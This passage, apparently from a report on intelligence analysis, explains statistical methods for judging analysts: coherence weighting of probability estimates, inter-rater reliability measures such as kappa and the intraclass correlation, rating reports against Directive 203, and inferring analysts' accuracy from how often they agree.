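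Coherence weighting only requires coherent judges to be more accurate on average at the task in hand, however rationality is defined. Researchers can test this requirement by comparing the accuracy of weighted and unweighted averages on questions with known answers.

### Turning incoherence into a weight

The formula that Mandel and colleagues applied to the British analysts comes from Wang and colleagues:

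weight = e^(−β × incoherence distance)

The user chooses the number β, which controls how heavily the formula penalizes incoherence. Mandel and colleagues set it to 5, which gives a judge with a distance of .5 a weight of .082, so about twelve such judges have as much influence as one perfectly coherent judge. If β is 0, every judge gets a weight of 1 and the result is the ordinary average. If β is very large, only the most coherent judges count.

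The group's probability is the weighted average of the individual ones:

group probability = (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a judge's weight and y is the judge's probability, usually after coherentization. Suppose three analysts with incoherence distances of 0, .10 and .50 assign probabilities of .80, .60 and .20 to a claim. The unweighted average is .53. With β = 5, the weights are 1, .61 and .08, and the weighted average is .70.

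Collins and colleagues compared this exponential formula with two others. The relative formula, from a 2013 study, measures how much more coherent a judge is than the least coherent member of the group. The rank formula, from a 2019 study, uses only the order of the judges from most to least coherent. The table shows the weights each formula gives the same three analysts.

| Formula | Weight | β = 1 | β = 10 |
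|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−β × distance) | 1, .90, .61 | 1, .37, .01 |
| Relative | ((largest distance − distance) / largest distance)^β | 1, .80, 0 | 1, .11, 0 |
| Rank | (1 / rank)^β | 1, .50, .33 | 1, .001, .00002 |

Under the exponential formula, an analyst's weight depends only on their own answers. The relative formula always gives the least coherent analyst a weight of 0. If a fourth analyst with a distance of 1.00 joined the group, the weight of the analyst with a distance of .50 would rise from 0 to .50 (with β = 1), even though their answers had not changed. The rank formula depends only on the order of the distances, so distances of 0, .01 and .02 would produce the same weights as 0, .10 and .50.

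Collins and colleagues found no formula that was always best, but they prefer the exponential one because it behaves more predictably and allows milder weighting. Users still have to choose β to suit the test, because incoherence distance grows with the number of questions. With β = 5, the weight of the analyst with a distance of .10 would fall from .61 to .49 if that analyst made the same mistake in a second, unrelated case.

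### Elections, general knowledge and other tests

The largest test used predictions about the 2008 US presidential election. Wang and colleagues had nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 judges. Different judges had forecast different events, so the researchers combined weighting with a fast version of joint repair. They gave more weight either to judges whose estimates were more coherent or to judges whose estimates were closer to the consensus. Both kinds of weighting significantly improved accuracy over unweighted repair and took about as long to compute. But all the questions concerned one election, and state results tend to move together, so the estimates provide far fewer than half a million independent tests.

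Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked related questions specifically to measure coherence. Their experiments included the four statements about the moon landing. They repaired each person's answers and then weighted them, which improved accuracy by up to 30 percent over a simple average. The simple average used neither step, so this figure does not show how much of the gain came from weighting.

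*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of eliciting probabilities. Participants either gave probabilities directly or judged how probable one event was relative to another, and the researchers derived probabilities from these ratios. Repairing incoherent probabilities improved accuracy in every case, and more coherent judges were more accurate. Giving those judges more weight also helped, but how much depended on the elicitation method and the weighting formula. Weighting helped more on the questions that the researchers had used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

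### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues wanted to know why weighting works. They reanalysed answers to the general-knowledge questions from the 2013 study and to statistical problems that 2,858 people had solved in four experiments by Wu and colleagues (2017). For each set of problems, they simulated groups of 1 to 100 people by drawing participants at random, with repeats allowed. They repaired everyone's answers before averaging, so any further improvement came from the weights.

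The statistical problems concerned an island with two species of turtle that look alike but differ in how often they carry certain genes. Suppose 20 percent of the turtles are Bayosians and the rest Freqosians, and 70 percent of Bayosians and 30 percent of Freqosians carry one form of a gene. Then .14 + .24 = .38 of all turtles carry it, and a turtle that carries it is a Bayosian with probability .14 / .38 = .37. Half the participants received the proportion of each species and the gene rates within each species, and worked out the overall gene rates and the probability of each species given the gene. The other half did the reverse.

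In such a task, coherent reasoning produces the right answer. Collins and colleagues call this the causal route from coherence to accuracy. The general-knowledge questions work differently, because a student can't work out who first walked on the moon by reasoning carefully about probabilities. But a student who knows that it was Neil Armstrong will give a probability of 1 for "Armstrong", 0 for "Aldrin" and 1 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are coherent even if the student has never heard of additivity. This is the diagnostic route, in which coherence is a sign of knowledge because knowledge makes people coherent.

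Weighting reduced the mean absolute error by up to 21.4 percent for general knowledge and 38.0 percent for the turtle problems, compared with an unweighted average. Unweighted averaging cannot reduce this error for general knowledge, because the correct value for each statement is 0 or 1. Nobody can be too high on a true statement or too low on a false one, so errors never cancel. If two students give .9 and .6 to a true statement, their errors are .1 and .4, and their average of .75 has an error of .25, the mean of the two errors. The whole reduction for general knowledge must therefore have come from giving more weight to students who knew more.

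Both percentages are best cases. Collins and colleagues tried 1,800 combinations of formula, β, group size and source of the weights for each version of the task, and an agency would have to choose one without knowing the answers. The best results also came from simulated groups of 100. For general knowledge, the researchers drew these groups from only 30 or 28 students, so the same people appeared several times in each group. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so judges.

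The causal route may seem to conflict with the tribes problem, where weighting did not help the British analysts. This may be because the two tests of coherence differed. An analyst could give the four tribes probabilities that summed to 1 without using the evidence properly, whereas the turtle test checked the answers against Bayes' theorem.

### Why it helps to separate related questions

The general-knowledge experiment had two versions. In the grouped version, students judged all four statements about a topic in a row. In the spaced version, they judged one statement from every topic before returning to any topic for a second, so dozens of questions usually came between related ones.

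Weighting worked better in the spaced version than in the grouped version. With two judges, the weighted average beat the unweighted one in more than 82 percent of simulations for the spaced version and more than 59 percent for the grouped version. The weighted average won every simulation with 11 or more judges in the spaced version, and with 27 or more in the grouped version.

Suppose a student is unsure who was first on the moon and gives Armstrong a probability of .6 and Aldrin .3. If "Armstrong or Aldrin" comes next, a student who knows the addition rule can answer .9 and be coherent. If it comes an hour later, the student may have forgotten the earlier answers and say .7. The incoherence distance is then .12, and with β = 10 the weight falls from 1 to .32. A student who knows the answer gives 1, 0 and 1 whenever the question comes, and keeps full weight. Spacing related questions apart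 therefore exposes people who are coherent only because they can do the sum, without penalizing those who know the facts.

The best way to ask the questions depends on whether answering them takes reasoning or knowledge. If the answer follows from the numbers in the problem, Collins and colleagues recommend making the logical relations as clear as possible, since helping people reason coherently should also make them more accurate. If the answer depends on what people know, they recommend scattering the questions and letting people contradict themselves. Forecasting usually takes both, so the choice is less clear. Scattering the questions also works only if people cannot look up their earlier answers, and analysts normally keep notes.

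### Coherence on one topic and accuracy on another

Testing each analyst's coherence once and using the result for years would be convenient. Collins and colleagues tried something similar with students, setting their weights for each general-knowledge topic from their coherence on the other 59. The average error fell a little in the spaced version, though not steadily as groups grew, and hardly at all in the grouped version.

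The diagnostic route explains why. A student's consistent answers about the moon landing suggest knowledge of that topic, but not of the others. On the turtle problems, coherence on one kind of question predicted accuracy on another better, because both kinds required Bayes' theorem. The poker study fits this explanation, since sets of questions about cards and balls require much the same reasoning.

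Collins and colleagues conclude that weighting judges by their coherence on other topics has little potential benefit or harm. They suggest that coherence on closely related topics might work better, but did not test this. An agency that wanted the larger gains would have to include logically related questions in each assessment, such as who bombed Flight 103, who sponsored the bomber, and combinations of the two.

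### When the coherent judge is wrong

People who answer .5 to everything can be coherent by accident. In the turtle problems, these answers satisfy Bayes' theorem, since .5 × .5 / .5 = .5. Only four of the 2,858 participants answered this way, but they received full weight despite an average error of about .25.

With weighting as severe as β = 100, one of these people can outweigh dozens who reasoned well but made a small slip. This made larger groups less accurate, because they were more likely to include such a person. In one version of the turtle task, the average error rose slightly when the group grew from 25 to 100. If one person in 350 answers this way, a random group of 25 has a 7 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of 100 has a 25 percent chance.

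Choosing a different constraint can help detect judges who answer .5 to every question. Complementarity does not detect them, and Karvetski, Olson and colleagues got more accurate results when they left it out. In the moon-landing questions, additivity gives such a judge a distance of .29 and, with β = 10, a weight of only .06. Collins and colleagues also suggest finding and excluding people who give the same answer throughout. But answering .5 may be an honest and reasonable statement of ignorance, and penalizing it is then unfair to the judge, even if it improves the average.

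Confident people who are wrong present a harder problem. A student who is certain that Buzz Aldrin was first gives 0 for Armstrong, 1 for Aldrin and 1 for either. These answers are coherent, but their mean absolute error is .67. The unsure student who answered .6, .3 and .7 has a mean absolute error of only .33 but gets less weight, because .6 and .3 don't add up to .7. No formula based on coherence can distinguish a student who is sure of Aldrin from one who is sure of Armstrong.

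Raising β increases this risk. In the general-knowledge simulations, a high β often gave nearly all the weight to people who were both coherent and certain. They were usually right, so the average error fell. But the share of simulations in which weighting helped also fell slightly, because their occasional confident mistakes produced very large errors.

In Arkes and colleagues' AIDS example, the combined estimate depends heavily on the weighting formula. The person who denies that HIV causes AIDS has an incoherence distance of 0. The other person, who gives a 99.9 percent probability that it does and a 1 percent probability that it doesn't, has a distance of .006. After repair, their unweighted average probability that HIV causes AIDS is .50. The exponential formula lowers this only to .49 with β = 10, but to .35 with β = 100. The relative formula lowers it to .01 because it gives the less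 coherent person no weight.

As further safeguards, Collins and colleagues suggest letting people skip questions they cannot answer and asking the same question twice to see whether the answer changes. Repeating a question can identify people who were coherent by luck, but not someone who always answers .5 or an analyst in 1989 who was certain that the PFLP-GC had bombed Flight 103, because both would give the same answer again.

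## How far analysts agree, and how agreement is measured

A coherence test compares one analyst's answers with each other. When several analysts study the same material, researchers can also compare answers between analysts, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. Analysts may agree or disagree about the quality of a report, the reliability of a source or the probability of a hypothesis, and agreement on one does not imply agreement on the others. For example, two reviewers might agree that a report blaming the PFLP-GC for the Lockerbie bombing and a report blaming Libya are equally well argued, yet disagree about who planted the bomb.

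### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. Suppose two analysts each screen the same 100 intercepted messages and flag the ones that suggest a threat:

| | Second analyst flags | Second analyst does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst flags | 1 | 5 |
| First analyst does not flag | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 messages, which sounds impressive. But each of them flagged only 6 messages, and two people who flagged 6 percent at random would agree on .06 × .06 + .94 × .94 = .8872 of them. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

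kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (.90 − .8872) / (1 − .8872) = .11. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each analyst had instead flagged 50 messages, with 45 in common, they would still have agreed on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement would have been .50 and kappa would have been .80.

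The low value is informative because the two analysts flagged 11 messages between them and agreed on only one. Nearly all their agreement was on messages that neither flagged. However, kappa also depends on the share of messages that are real threats. Suppose two analysts independently misclassify 5 percent of threatening messages and 5 percent of harmless ones. They agree on 90.5 percent of messages regardless of that share. Their kappa is .81 if half the messages are real threats, but .25 if only 2 percent are. A low kappa can therefore mean that the analysts are careless or that threats are rare.

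Basic kappa treats all disagreements equally, so a disagreement between "poor" and "fair" counts as much as one between "poor" and "excellent". *Beyond kappa* (1999) reviews many extensions of kappa, including versions for ordered categories.

### Agreement on numerical ratings

Researchers comparing numerical scores have to decide what counts as agreement. Suppose one reviewer gives three reports 10, 15 and 20 points, and another gives them 15, 20 and 25. The reviewers rank the reports identically and their scores have a correlation of 1, but they never give a report the same score. They have perfect consistency but no consensus. Stemler argues in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* that describing agreement as a single concept can mislead for this reason. An agency that wants to pick the best report needs consistency,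 while one that rejects every report below 18 points needs consensus.

The intraclass correlation compares how much ratings vary between reports with how much they vary within a report. In its simplest form it is

r = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where k is the number of ratings per report, B is k times the variance of the reports' average ratings, and W is the average variance among the ratings of the same report. The three reports in the example have average ratings of 12.5, 17.5 and 22.5, which have a variance of 25, so B is 2 × 25 = 50. Each pair of ratings has a variance of 12.5, so W is 12.5. The intraclass correlation is (50 − 12.5) / (50 + 12.5) = .60, because this version counts the second reviewer's generosity as error. Other versions ignore such constant differences and would give 1.

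The same statistic can measure how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Intrarater Reliability* (2008) gives an example in which ten people each had their cholesterol measured twice. B was 1,323.56 and W was 18.25, so the intraclass correlation was .973. About 97 percent of the variation came from differences between people, and the rest from differences between measurements of the same person. The correlation would be the same if the equipment always read 20 points too high.

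Like kappa, the intraclass correlation depends on what is being rated. Suppose real differences in quality between reports produce a variance of 4 in the ratings, and reviewers' errors add a variance of 6. The reliability of a single rating is then 4 / (4 + 6) = .40. If the same reviewers rated a more uniform set of reports, with a real variance of 1, their reliability would be 1 / (1 + 6) = .14. By a common convention, values below .40 are poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and .75 or higher excellent. These labels don't account for how varied the reports were.

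### Averaging several ratings

Averaging ratings reduces the error. If three reviewers with independent errors rate each report, the error variance of their average falls from 6 to 2, while the real variance stays at 4. The reliability of the average is therefore 4 / 6 = .67. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from the reliability of a single rating, r, and the number of reviewers, k:

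R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = .40 and k = 3, R = 1.20 / 1.80 = .67. The gains shrink quickly as the group grows, and an agency would need 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of .90. The formula assumes that reviewers are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Their errors may not be independent if they discuss a report before scoring it.

### Why reliability limits accuracy

Low reliability also limits how closely ratings can follow the truth. The standard argument treats each rating as the sum of two parts: the average that a very large group of similar reviewers would give the report, and the individual reviewer's random error. If the error is unrelated to the truth, only the first part can help the rating follow it, so

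correlation with truth = √r × correlation of the large-group average with truth

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation between a single rating and the truth cannot exceed √r, where r is the reliability of a single rating. For r = .40, the maximum is .63. Averaging several reviewers' ratings raises the maximum, as the table shows for reviewers whose individual reliability is .40.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation with truth |
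|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .63 |
| 2 | .57 | .76 |
| 3 | .67 | .82 |
| 5 | .77 | .88 |
| 10 | .87 | .93 |

Reviewers' ratings reach the ceiling only if the large-group average correlates perfectly with the truth. If that correlation is .50, one reviewer's ratings correlate .32 with the truth, and three reviewers' combined ratings correlate .41. If the large-group average is unrelated to the truth, so are the ratings, however reliable they are. The ceiling also applies only to correlation, which is unaffected by constant errors. Analysts' probabilities can all be 20 points too high and still correlate perfectly with the correct values.

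The argument fails when analysts disagree because they know different things. Suppose the threat from a group depends equally on its money and its weapons, which are unrelated. One analyst sees only bank records and judges the money perfectly, while another sees only satellite images and judges the weapons perfectly. Their threat ratings have a correlation of 0, so the formula would put the ceiling at 0. Yet each analyst's ratings have a correlation of .71 with the truth, and the average of their ratings has a correlation of 1. The formula is wrong here because it treats the information that only one analyst has as random error. The ceiling is therefore most reliable when all the analysts work from the same evidence.

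For an individual analyst, repeat reliability gives a better ceiling on accuracy than agreement with other analysts does. Both of these analysts would repeat their answers exactly, so their disagreement does not limit how accurate either can be. An analyst who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday, with no new information, is limited by that inconsistency regardless of whether colleagues agree.

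### Rating reports against Directive 203

The US intelligence community grades analytic reports with a scale that applies the tradecraft standards of Directive 203. Marcoci and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether different people use the scale in the same way. The reports came from SWARM, a University of Melbourne project funded by a US intelligence research agency to build an online platform for teams of analysts. The reports were answers to invented problems that contained all the information needed to solve them.

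The researchers dropped the scale's standard on explaining changes from earlier assessments, which did not apply to invented problems. That left eight criteria, such as describing sources properly and analysing alternatives, each worth up to 3 points. In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London had about 30 minutes to study the scale. Nearly all then rated two reports, so that each of 27 reports received three ratings. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, rating a practice report and agreeing on its scores. Each student then rated one of 13 reports alone.

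| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of three raters' scores | .29 | .61 |
| 95% confidence interval | −.33 to .65 | −.10 to .89 |
| Average difference between two raters, in points | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Correlation with expert ratings | .29 | .61 |

The reliabilities appear to be for the average of three ratings, because some of their confidence intervals extend below −.5, the lowest possible value for a single rating when each report has three. If so, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of a single rater at about .12 without practice and .34 with it. Marcoci and colleagues call the effect of training on lone raters negligible and conclude that no one should assess a report alone.

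The improvement for groups of three may be partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers chose the 13 reports for the second experiment because raters had disagreed about them most in the first. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise on a second attempt even without practice. Students who had practised together also rated the same report. If one group had settled on generous standards and another on strict ones, the reports they rated would have seemed to differ in quality, which would have raised the intraclass correlation.

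These explanations account less well for the closer match with expert ratings, because a group's private standards should weaken that match. But the experts were members of the SWARM team, and the comparison covers only 13 reports. Practice also brought raters closer on some criteria, including uncertainty and alternative hypotheses, but not on the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments or the clarity of the argument.

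A larger study by the same project, published in 2019 and summarized by van Gelder, gives more precise figures. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays rated all 64 reports over four days. Before starting, they spent two hours practising and settling differences over how to apply the criteria. The table compares the results with what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the reliability of a single rater.

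| Raters | Measured reliability | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .37 | – |
| 2 | .50 | .54 |
| 3 | .61 | .63 |
| 6 | .77 | .78 |
| 15 | .90 | .90 |

A single rater's reliability of .37 limits the correlation between that rater's scores and the truth to about .60, compared with .78 for the average of three raters. The researchers recommended at least three raters per report. They also found that dropping the criterion on charts and other visual material raised the reliability of three raters from .61 to .76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would.

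The criterion called "makes accurate judgments and assessments" correlated little with the other criteria. To score it, raters marked whether the report's judgments were "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", without comparing them with the facts.

None of these raters worked in intelligence. Professional evaluators have more training and may agree more, but real reports are harder to assess than answers to self-contained problems. The researchers could not say which difference affects agreement more.

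### Criticisms of the rating scale

van Gelder, who also belonged to the SWARM project, thinks that the scale reflects decades of experience but has serious flaws as a measuring instrument. Its validity is hard to test because agencies have no independent measure of a report's quality to compare it with. Raters in the 2019 study complained of "box-ticking", which van Gelder sees as a sign that the scale may reward the appearance of good analysis. A tired rater can give credit for a section headed "assumptions" without working out which assumptions the report really makes.

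Some standards combine several requirements. The first covers sources, data and methods, so it is unclear how to rate a report that describes its sources in detail but never mentions its methods. Other standards overlap. The scale rates argument and consideration of alternatives separately, but much intelligence analysis looks for the best explanation of the evidence, and an analyst cannot argue well for one explanation without considering others. The scale's 26 pages of guidance may also be too little for a novice, and more than an expert needs, since an expert could often spot a report's main fault without checking every requirement.

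The scale includes no rule for combining the ratings into one score. Simply adding them gives charts the same weight as logic, and a report with terrible reasoning can still score well if its other ratings are high. Van Gelder finds it more sensible to require minimum ratings, so that no report could be rated excellent overall without excellent reasoning.

Marcoci and colleagues tried a scoring system of this kind, and it did not make the ratings more reliable. For three raters, its reliability was about 0 without practice and .49 with practice, compared with .29 and .61 for simple addition. For two raters across all 13 reports in the second experiment, the minimum-rating system did slightly better than addition, at .51 against .47. Strict minimums can make ratings less reliable, even if they are more sensible in principle, because a disagreement about one criterion can change the overall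 grade. In a sum, such disagreements partly cancel.

The official procedure addresses part of the criticism. Two raters assess each report and discuss their ratings until they agree, and a third checks the result. They also write comments explaining each rating, so readers don't have to rely on the numbers alone. Marcoci and colleagues expect this procedure, together with the training that all US analysts receive, to make official ratings more reliable than their students' ratings. But they tested averages of separate ratings, and discussion may work better or worse than averaging. A persuasive first rater could lead the others to accept a mistake. Splitting up the combined standards, as suggested in the criticism, would also lengthen an already laborious scale.

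### Rating sources and information

Before analysts write a report, they have to decide how much to trust the information in it. They often use the Admiralty Code, the NATO system from the graffiti experiment, which grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. One person usually assigns the grades and another interprets them, so disagreement can arise at either step.

The rules require people to assign the two grades independently, since a good source can pass on a false rumour, but in practice the grades tend to match. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1968 study in which people mostly assigned pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. If people grade the information by its source, the second grade adds little to the first.

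The interpretation of the grades also varies. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes two tasks, done by US army captains, that should have given matching results. In the first, the captains read differently graded reports about two camps and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the second, they gave a probability for each combination of grades. A captain who thought an A3 report pointed to a likelier attack than a C1 report should have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the probabilities were equal or in the opposite order, and the vast majority of captains had some such cases.

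Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, measured repeat reliability by having analysts judge some combinations of grades twice. For each combination, analysts judged the probability that information with those grades was accurate. Their two answers were closer when the grades agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 (a completely reliable source with an improbable claim) or E1 (an unreliable source with a claim that others confirm). One would expect this if analysts are unsure which grade to believe and settle the conflict differently each time.

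Kelly and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later questioned that result. The 2023 scoring rule tended to produce smaller errors when an analyst's two answers were near the ends of the scale. Answers for A1 and E5 usually are, so these combinations would have looked more reliable even if analysts had been equally unsure about every combination.

In their own experiments, Kelly and colleagues instead used a new rule that mildly penalizes extreme answers. They tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Everyone saw six combinations of grades and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate and informative information with those grades would be and how likely they would be to use it. They answered each question twice, with other questions in between.

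Under the new rule, the analysts repeated their own judgments most closely when the grades conflicted mildly, as in A3, and least closely when the grades agreed. Members of the public also did best with mild conflicts, but only the difference between mild and strong conflicts was statistically significant. The original finding no longer held when Kelly and colleagues applied the new rule to the 57 analysts in the 2023 data. The average error was .30 for grades that agreed, .20 for mild conflicts and .23 for strong ones.

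But a rule that penalizes extreme answers may bias the comparison in the other direction. Comparing A5 and E1 with C3 is fairer, because C3's grades agree but its answers also tend to lie near the middle of the scale. The average error was .16 for C3, .21 for A5 and .24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether conflicting grades make analysts less consistent.

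Analysts who were less consistent when repeating their answers for one kind of combination tended to be less consistent for the others too, with correlations from .28 to .51. This pattern was weaker among members of the public.

The wording of a question also affected how analysts resolved a conflict. On average, they judged E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 information more trustworthy. Two analysts might therefore appear to disagree about a report when one is thinking about the claim and the other about the person who made it.

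### Agreement on the probability of a hypothesis

Few published figures show how closely intelligence analysts agree about the probability of a hypothesis. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, states that analysts' decisions may differ significantly from their peers' and from their own earlier ones. It describes a software tool for British military signals intelligence that learns analysts' preferences and combines their scores. In trials, the tool made both individuals and teams more effective, but this result does not show how far apart their judgments had been.

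The tribes experiment provides some indirect evidence on agreement, although the researchers mainly compared the analysts' answers with the correct ones rather than with each other. In their written conclusions, 17 of 49 analysts named the Conda as the most likely tribe. Two analysts picked at random from the 49 would both have named the Conda about one time in nine. The evidence was unusually clear and everyone saw all of it, so the low agreement came from how the analysts reasoned and not from access to different sources.

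When analysts give probabilities, they can disagree simply because one of them is incoherent, a problem that does not arise with ratings of reports. Suppose one analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of .2, .3, .4 and .3, and another gives them .15, .25, .35 and .25. They differ on every tribe, but moving the first analyst's answers to the nearest coherent set makes the two agree exactly. Researchers could separate disagreement about the evidence from arithmetic mistakes by measuring agreement before and after this correction.

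Verbal probabilities can make agreement between analysts look higher or lower than it is. Under Directive 203, two analysts with estimates of .56 and .79 both write "likely", while two with estimates of .54 and .56 write "roughly even chance" and "likely". Raw agreement on words would count the first pair as agreeing and the second as disagreeing, although the first pair's estimates are more than ten times as far apart. Kappa would have the same problem because it uses only the categories.

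An agency could collect better data by having several analysts write down numerical probabilities for the same hypotheses before discussing them. It would need many hypotheses, since the intraclass correlation cannot be estimated from one, and some would have to be much more probable than others. It would also have to record what each analyst had read, so that it could tell errors from differences in information.

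## What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose an agency asks three analysts whether each of 1,000 intercepted documents is genuine. The agency does not know the answers, but it can count how often each pair of analysts agrees. If the analysts' errors are independent, the agency can calculate each analyst's accuracy from these counts. If the analysts share mistakes, the same calculation can rank the least accurate analyst first.

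### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose the three analysts are right 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time, and that an error by one does not make an error by another more or less likely. Two analysts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for analysts with accuracies p and q

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first and second analysts agree on .8 × .7 + .2 × .3 = .62 of the documents. The first and third agree on .56, and the second and third on .54.

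The agency sees only these three rates. To recover the accuracies, it can express each one as an edge over guessing, e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula for agreement then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁ × e₂

The calculation takes four steps:

1. The rate of .62 gives e₁ × e₂ = .24, the rate of .56 gives e₁ × e₃ = .12, and the rate of .54 gives e₂ × e₃ = .08.
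2. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves e₁² = .24 × .12 / .08 = .36, so e₁ = .6.
3. Dividing the first two products by .6 gives e₂ = .4 and e₃ = .2.
4. Since p = (1 + e) / 2, the accuracies are .8, .7 and .6.

The square root in the second step could also be −.6. All three edges would then be negative and the accuracies would be .2, .3 and .4, which produce the same agreement rates. The agency therefore has to assume that at least one analyst beats chance, which implies that all three do because their edges must have the same sign. The assumption is usually reasonable, but an adversary who plants convincing forgeries may push every analyst's accuracy below 50 percent.

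The agreement rate between two analysts is not enough to determine their accuracies. A rate of .62 fits accuracies of .8 and .7, but also 1 and .62. Small samples also make the estimates less reliable. With 100 documents instead of 1,000, each agreement rate has a standard error of about .05. If the rate for the second and third analysts came out as .59 instead of .54, the calculation would give accuracies of .70, .80 and .65, and the second analyst would appear to be the best.

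### When judges share mistakes

Now suppose that two analysts with an accuracy of .6 always give the same answer, and that a third, independent analyst has an accuracy of .8. The pair agrees on every document, and each member agrees with the third analyst on .6 × .8 + .4 × .2 = .56 of them. The estimated products of the edges are 1, .12 and .12, so e₁² = 1 × .12 / .12 = 1. The method therefore gives both members of the pair an accuracy of 1 and the third analyst an accuracy of .56, which ranks the most accurate analyst last.

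The two analysts may have copied each other, learned the same bad rule from the same instructor, or trusted the same false report. The three rates don't reveal this, because three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution.

With a fourth analyst, the agency can check whether errors are independent. It can split the four analysts into two pairs in three ways and, for each split, multiply the two pairs' products of edges. If all four make independent errors, the three results are equal. Suppose the fourth analyst errs independently and has an accuracy of .7. Pairing the two copiers with each other gives 1 × .24 = .24, while either of the other splits gives .12 × .08 = .0096. Some analysts must be sharing mistakes, but the agency cannot tell which ones from these numbers. The same answers would result if the two copiers were always right and the other two analysts tended to err on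 the same documents. To choose between these explanations, the agency needs outside information, such as a record of what each analyst had read.

Analysts' errors can also coincide because some questions are harder than others. Suppose three analysts work separately, and each judges 95 percent of the easy documents and 45 percent of the hard ones correctly. If half the documents are hard, each analyst's accuracy is 70 percent. Any two of them agree on 90.5 percent of the easy documents and 50.5 percent of the hard ones, or 70.5 percent overall. From that rate, the method gives an accuracy of 82 percent.

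### Estimating error rates and answers together

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general version of this idea. They treated the true answer to each case as an unobserved category, or latent class, and estimated a full table of error rates for each judge. An analyst who accepts most forgeries but rarely rejects a genuine document would have a high error rate in one part of the table and a low one in the other. Their method also handles more than two categories. It works as follows:

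1. Give each case a provisional answer, for example by treating the share of judges who chose a category as its probability.
2. Use these provisional answers as an answer key to estimate each judge's error rates and how common each category is.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

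The third step can give a different answer from the majority's. Suppose genuine and forged documents are equally common, the analyst with an accuracy of .8 says "genuine", and those with accuracies of .7 and .6 say "forged". The odds that the document is genuine are (.8 / .2) × (.3 / .7) × (.4 / .6) = 1.14, a probability of .53, so the best analyst's answer is slightly more likely to be right than the answer the other two gave.

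Because the method starts from the votes, it assumes that judges usually beat chance. It also assumes that their errors are independent within each true category. With the two copying analysts, it would adopt the pair's answer on every document and be right 60 percent of the time, although the third analyst alone would have been right 80 percent of the time. Later versions allow for differences in difficulty or for groups of similar judges, but they require further assumptions about how the errors are related.

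### Judges who resemble other judges

An agency that only wants to rank its analysts can use a simpler measure, each analyst's average agreement with the others. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, showed when this puts judges in the right order. If judge j is more accurate than judge i and errors are independent, judge j's expected average agreement is higher by

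(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2) / (N − 1) × (2p − 1)

where N is the number of judges and p is the average accuracy of everyone except i and j. The difference is positive whenever p is above .5. In the first example, the average agreement rates are .59, .58 and .55, which is the correct order but a narrow spread. In the example with the copying pair, they are .78 for each copier and .56 for the better analyst.

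Kurvers and colleagues tested the idea on four existing sets of yes/no judgments with known correct answers. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation between judges' average agreement with the others and their accuracy.

| Task | Judges | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding from a mammogram whether to recall a woman for more tests | 101 radiologists | 155 | .56 |
| Diagnosing melanoma from images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | .83 |
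| Forecasting world events | 90 forecasters | 94 | .84 |
| Choosing the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | .84 |

The forecasting questions are the closest to intelligence work. They came from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. One was whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

In all four sets, accurate judges gave similar answers, while inaccurate judges did not consistently agree with anyone, because there are more ways to be wrong over a series of cases than to be right. When Kurvers and colleagues chose judges by their agreement on some cases and tested them on others, about 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify judges who did well on the new cases. Groups of three that voted by majority were more accurate when their members tended to agree with one another. This conflicts with the common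 advice to make groups as diverse as possible, although the finding concerns only diversity of answers.

The result depends on conditions that these data happened to meet. Average accuracy was well above chance in every set, and the judges' decisions were only moderately correlated. In simulations, agreement still predicted accuracy when ten judges leaned towards the answers of one "opinion leader", except when this dependence was strongest and there were few decisions to compare. But everyone in those simulations leaned towards the leader equally. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when some judges' errors are more correlated than others', as with the copying pair.

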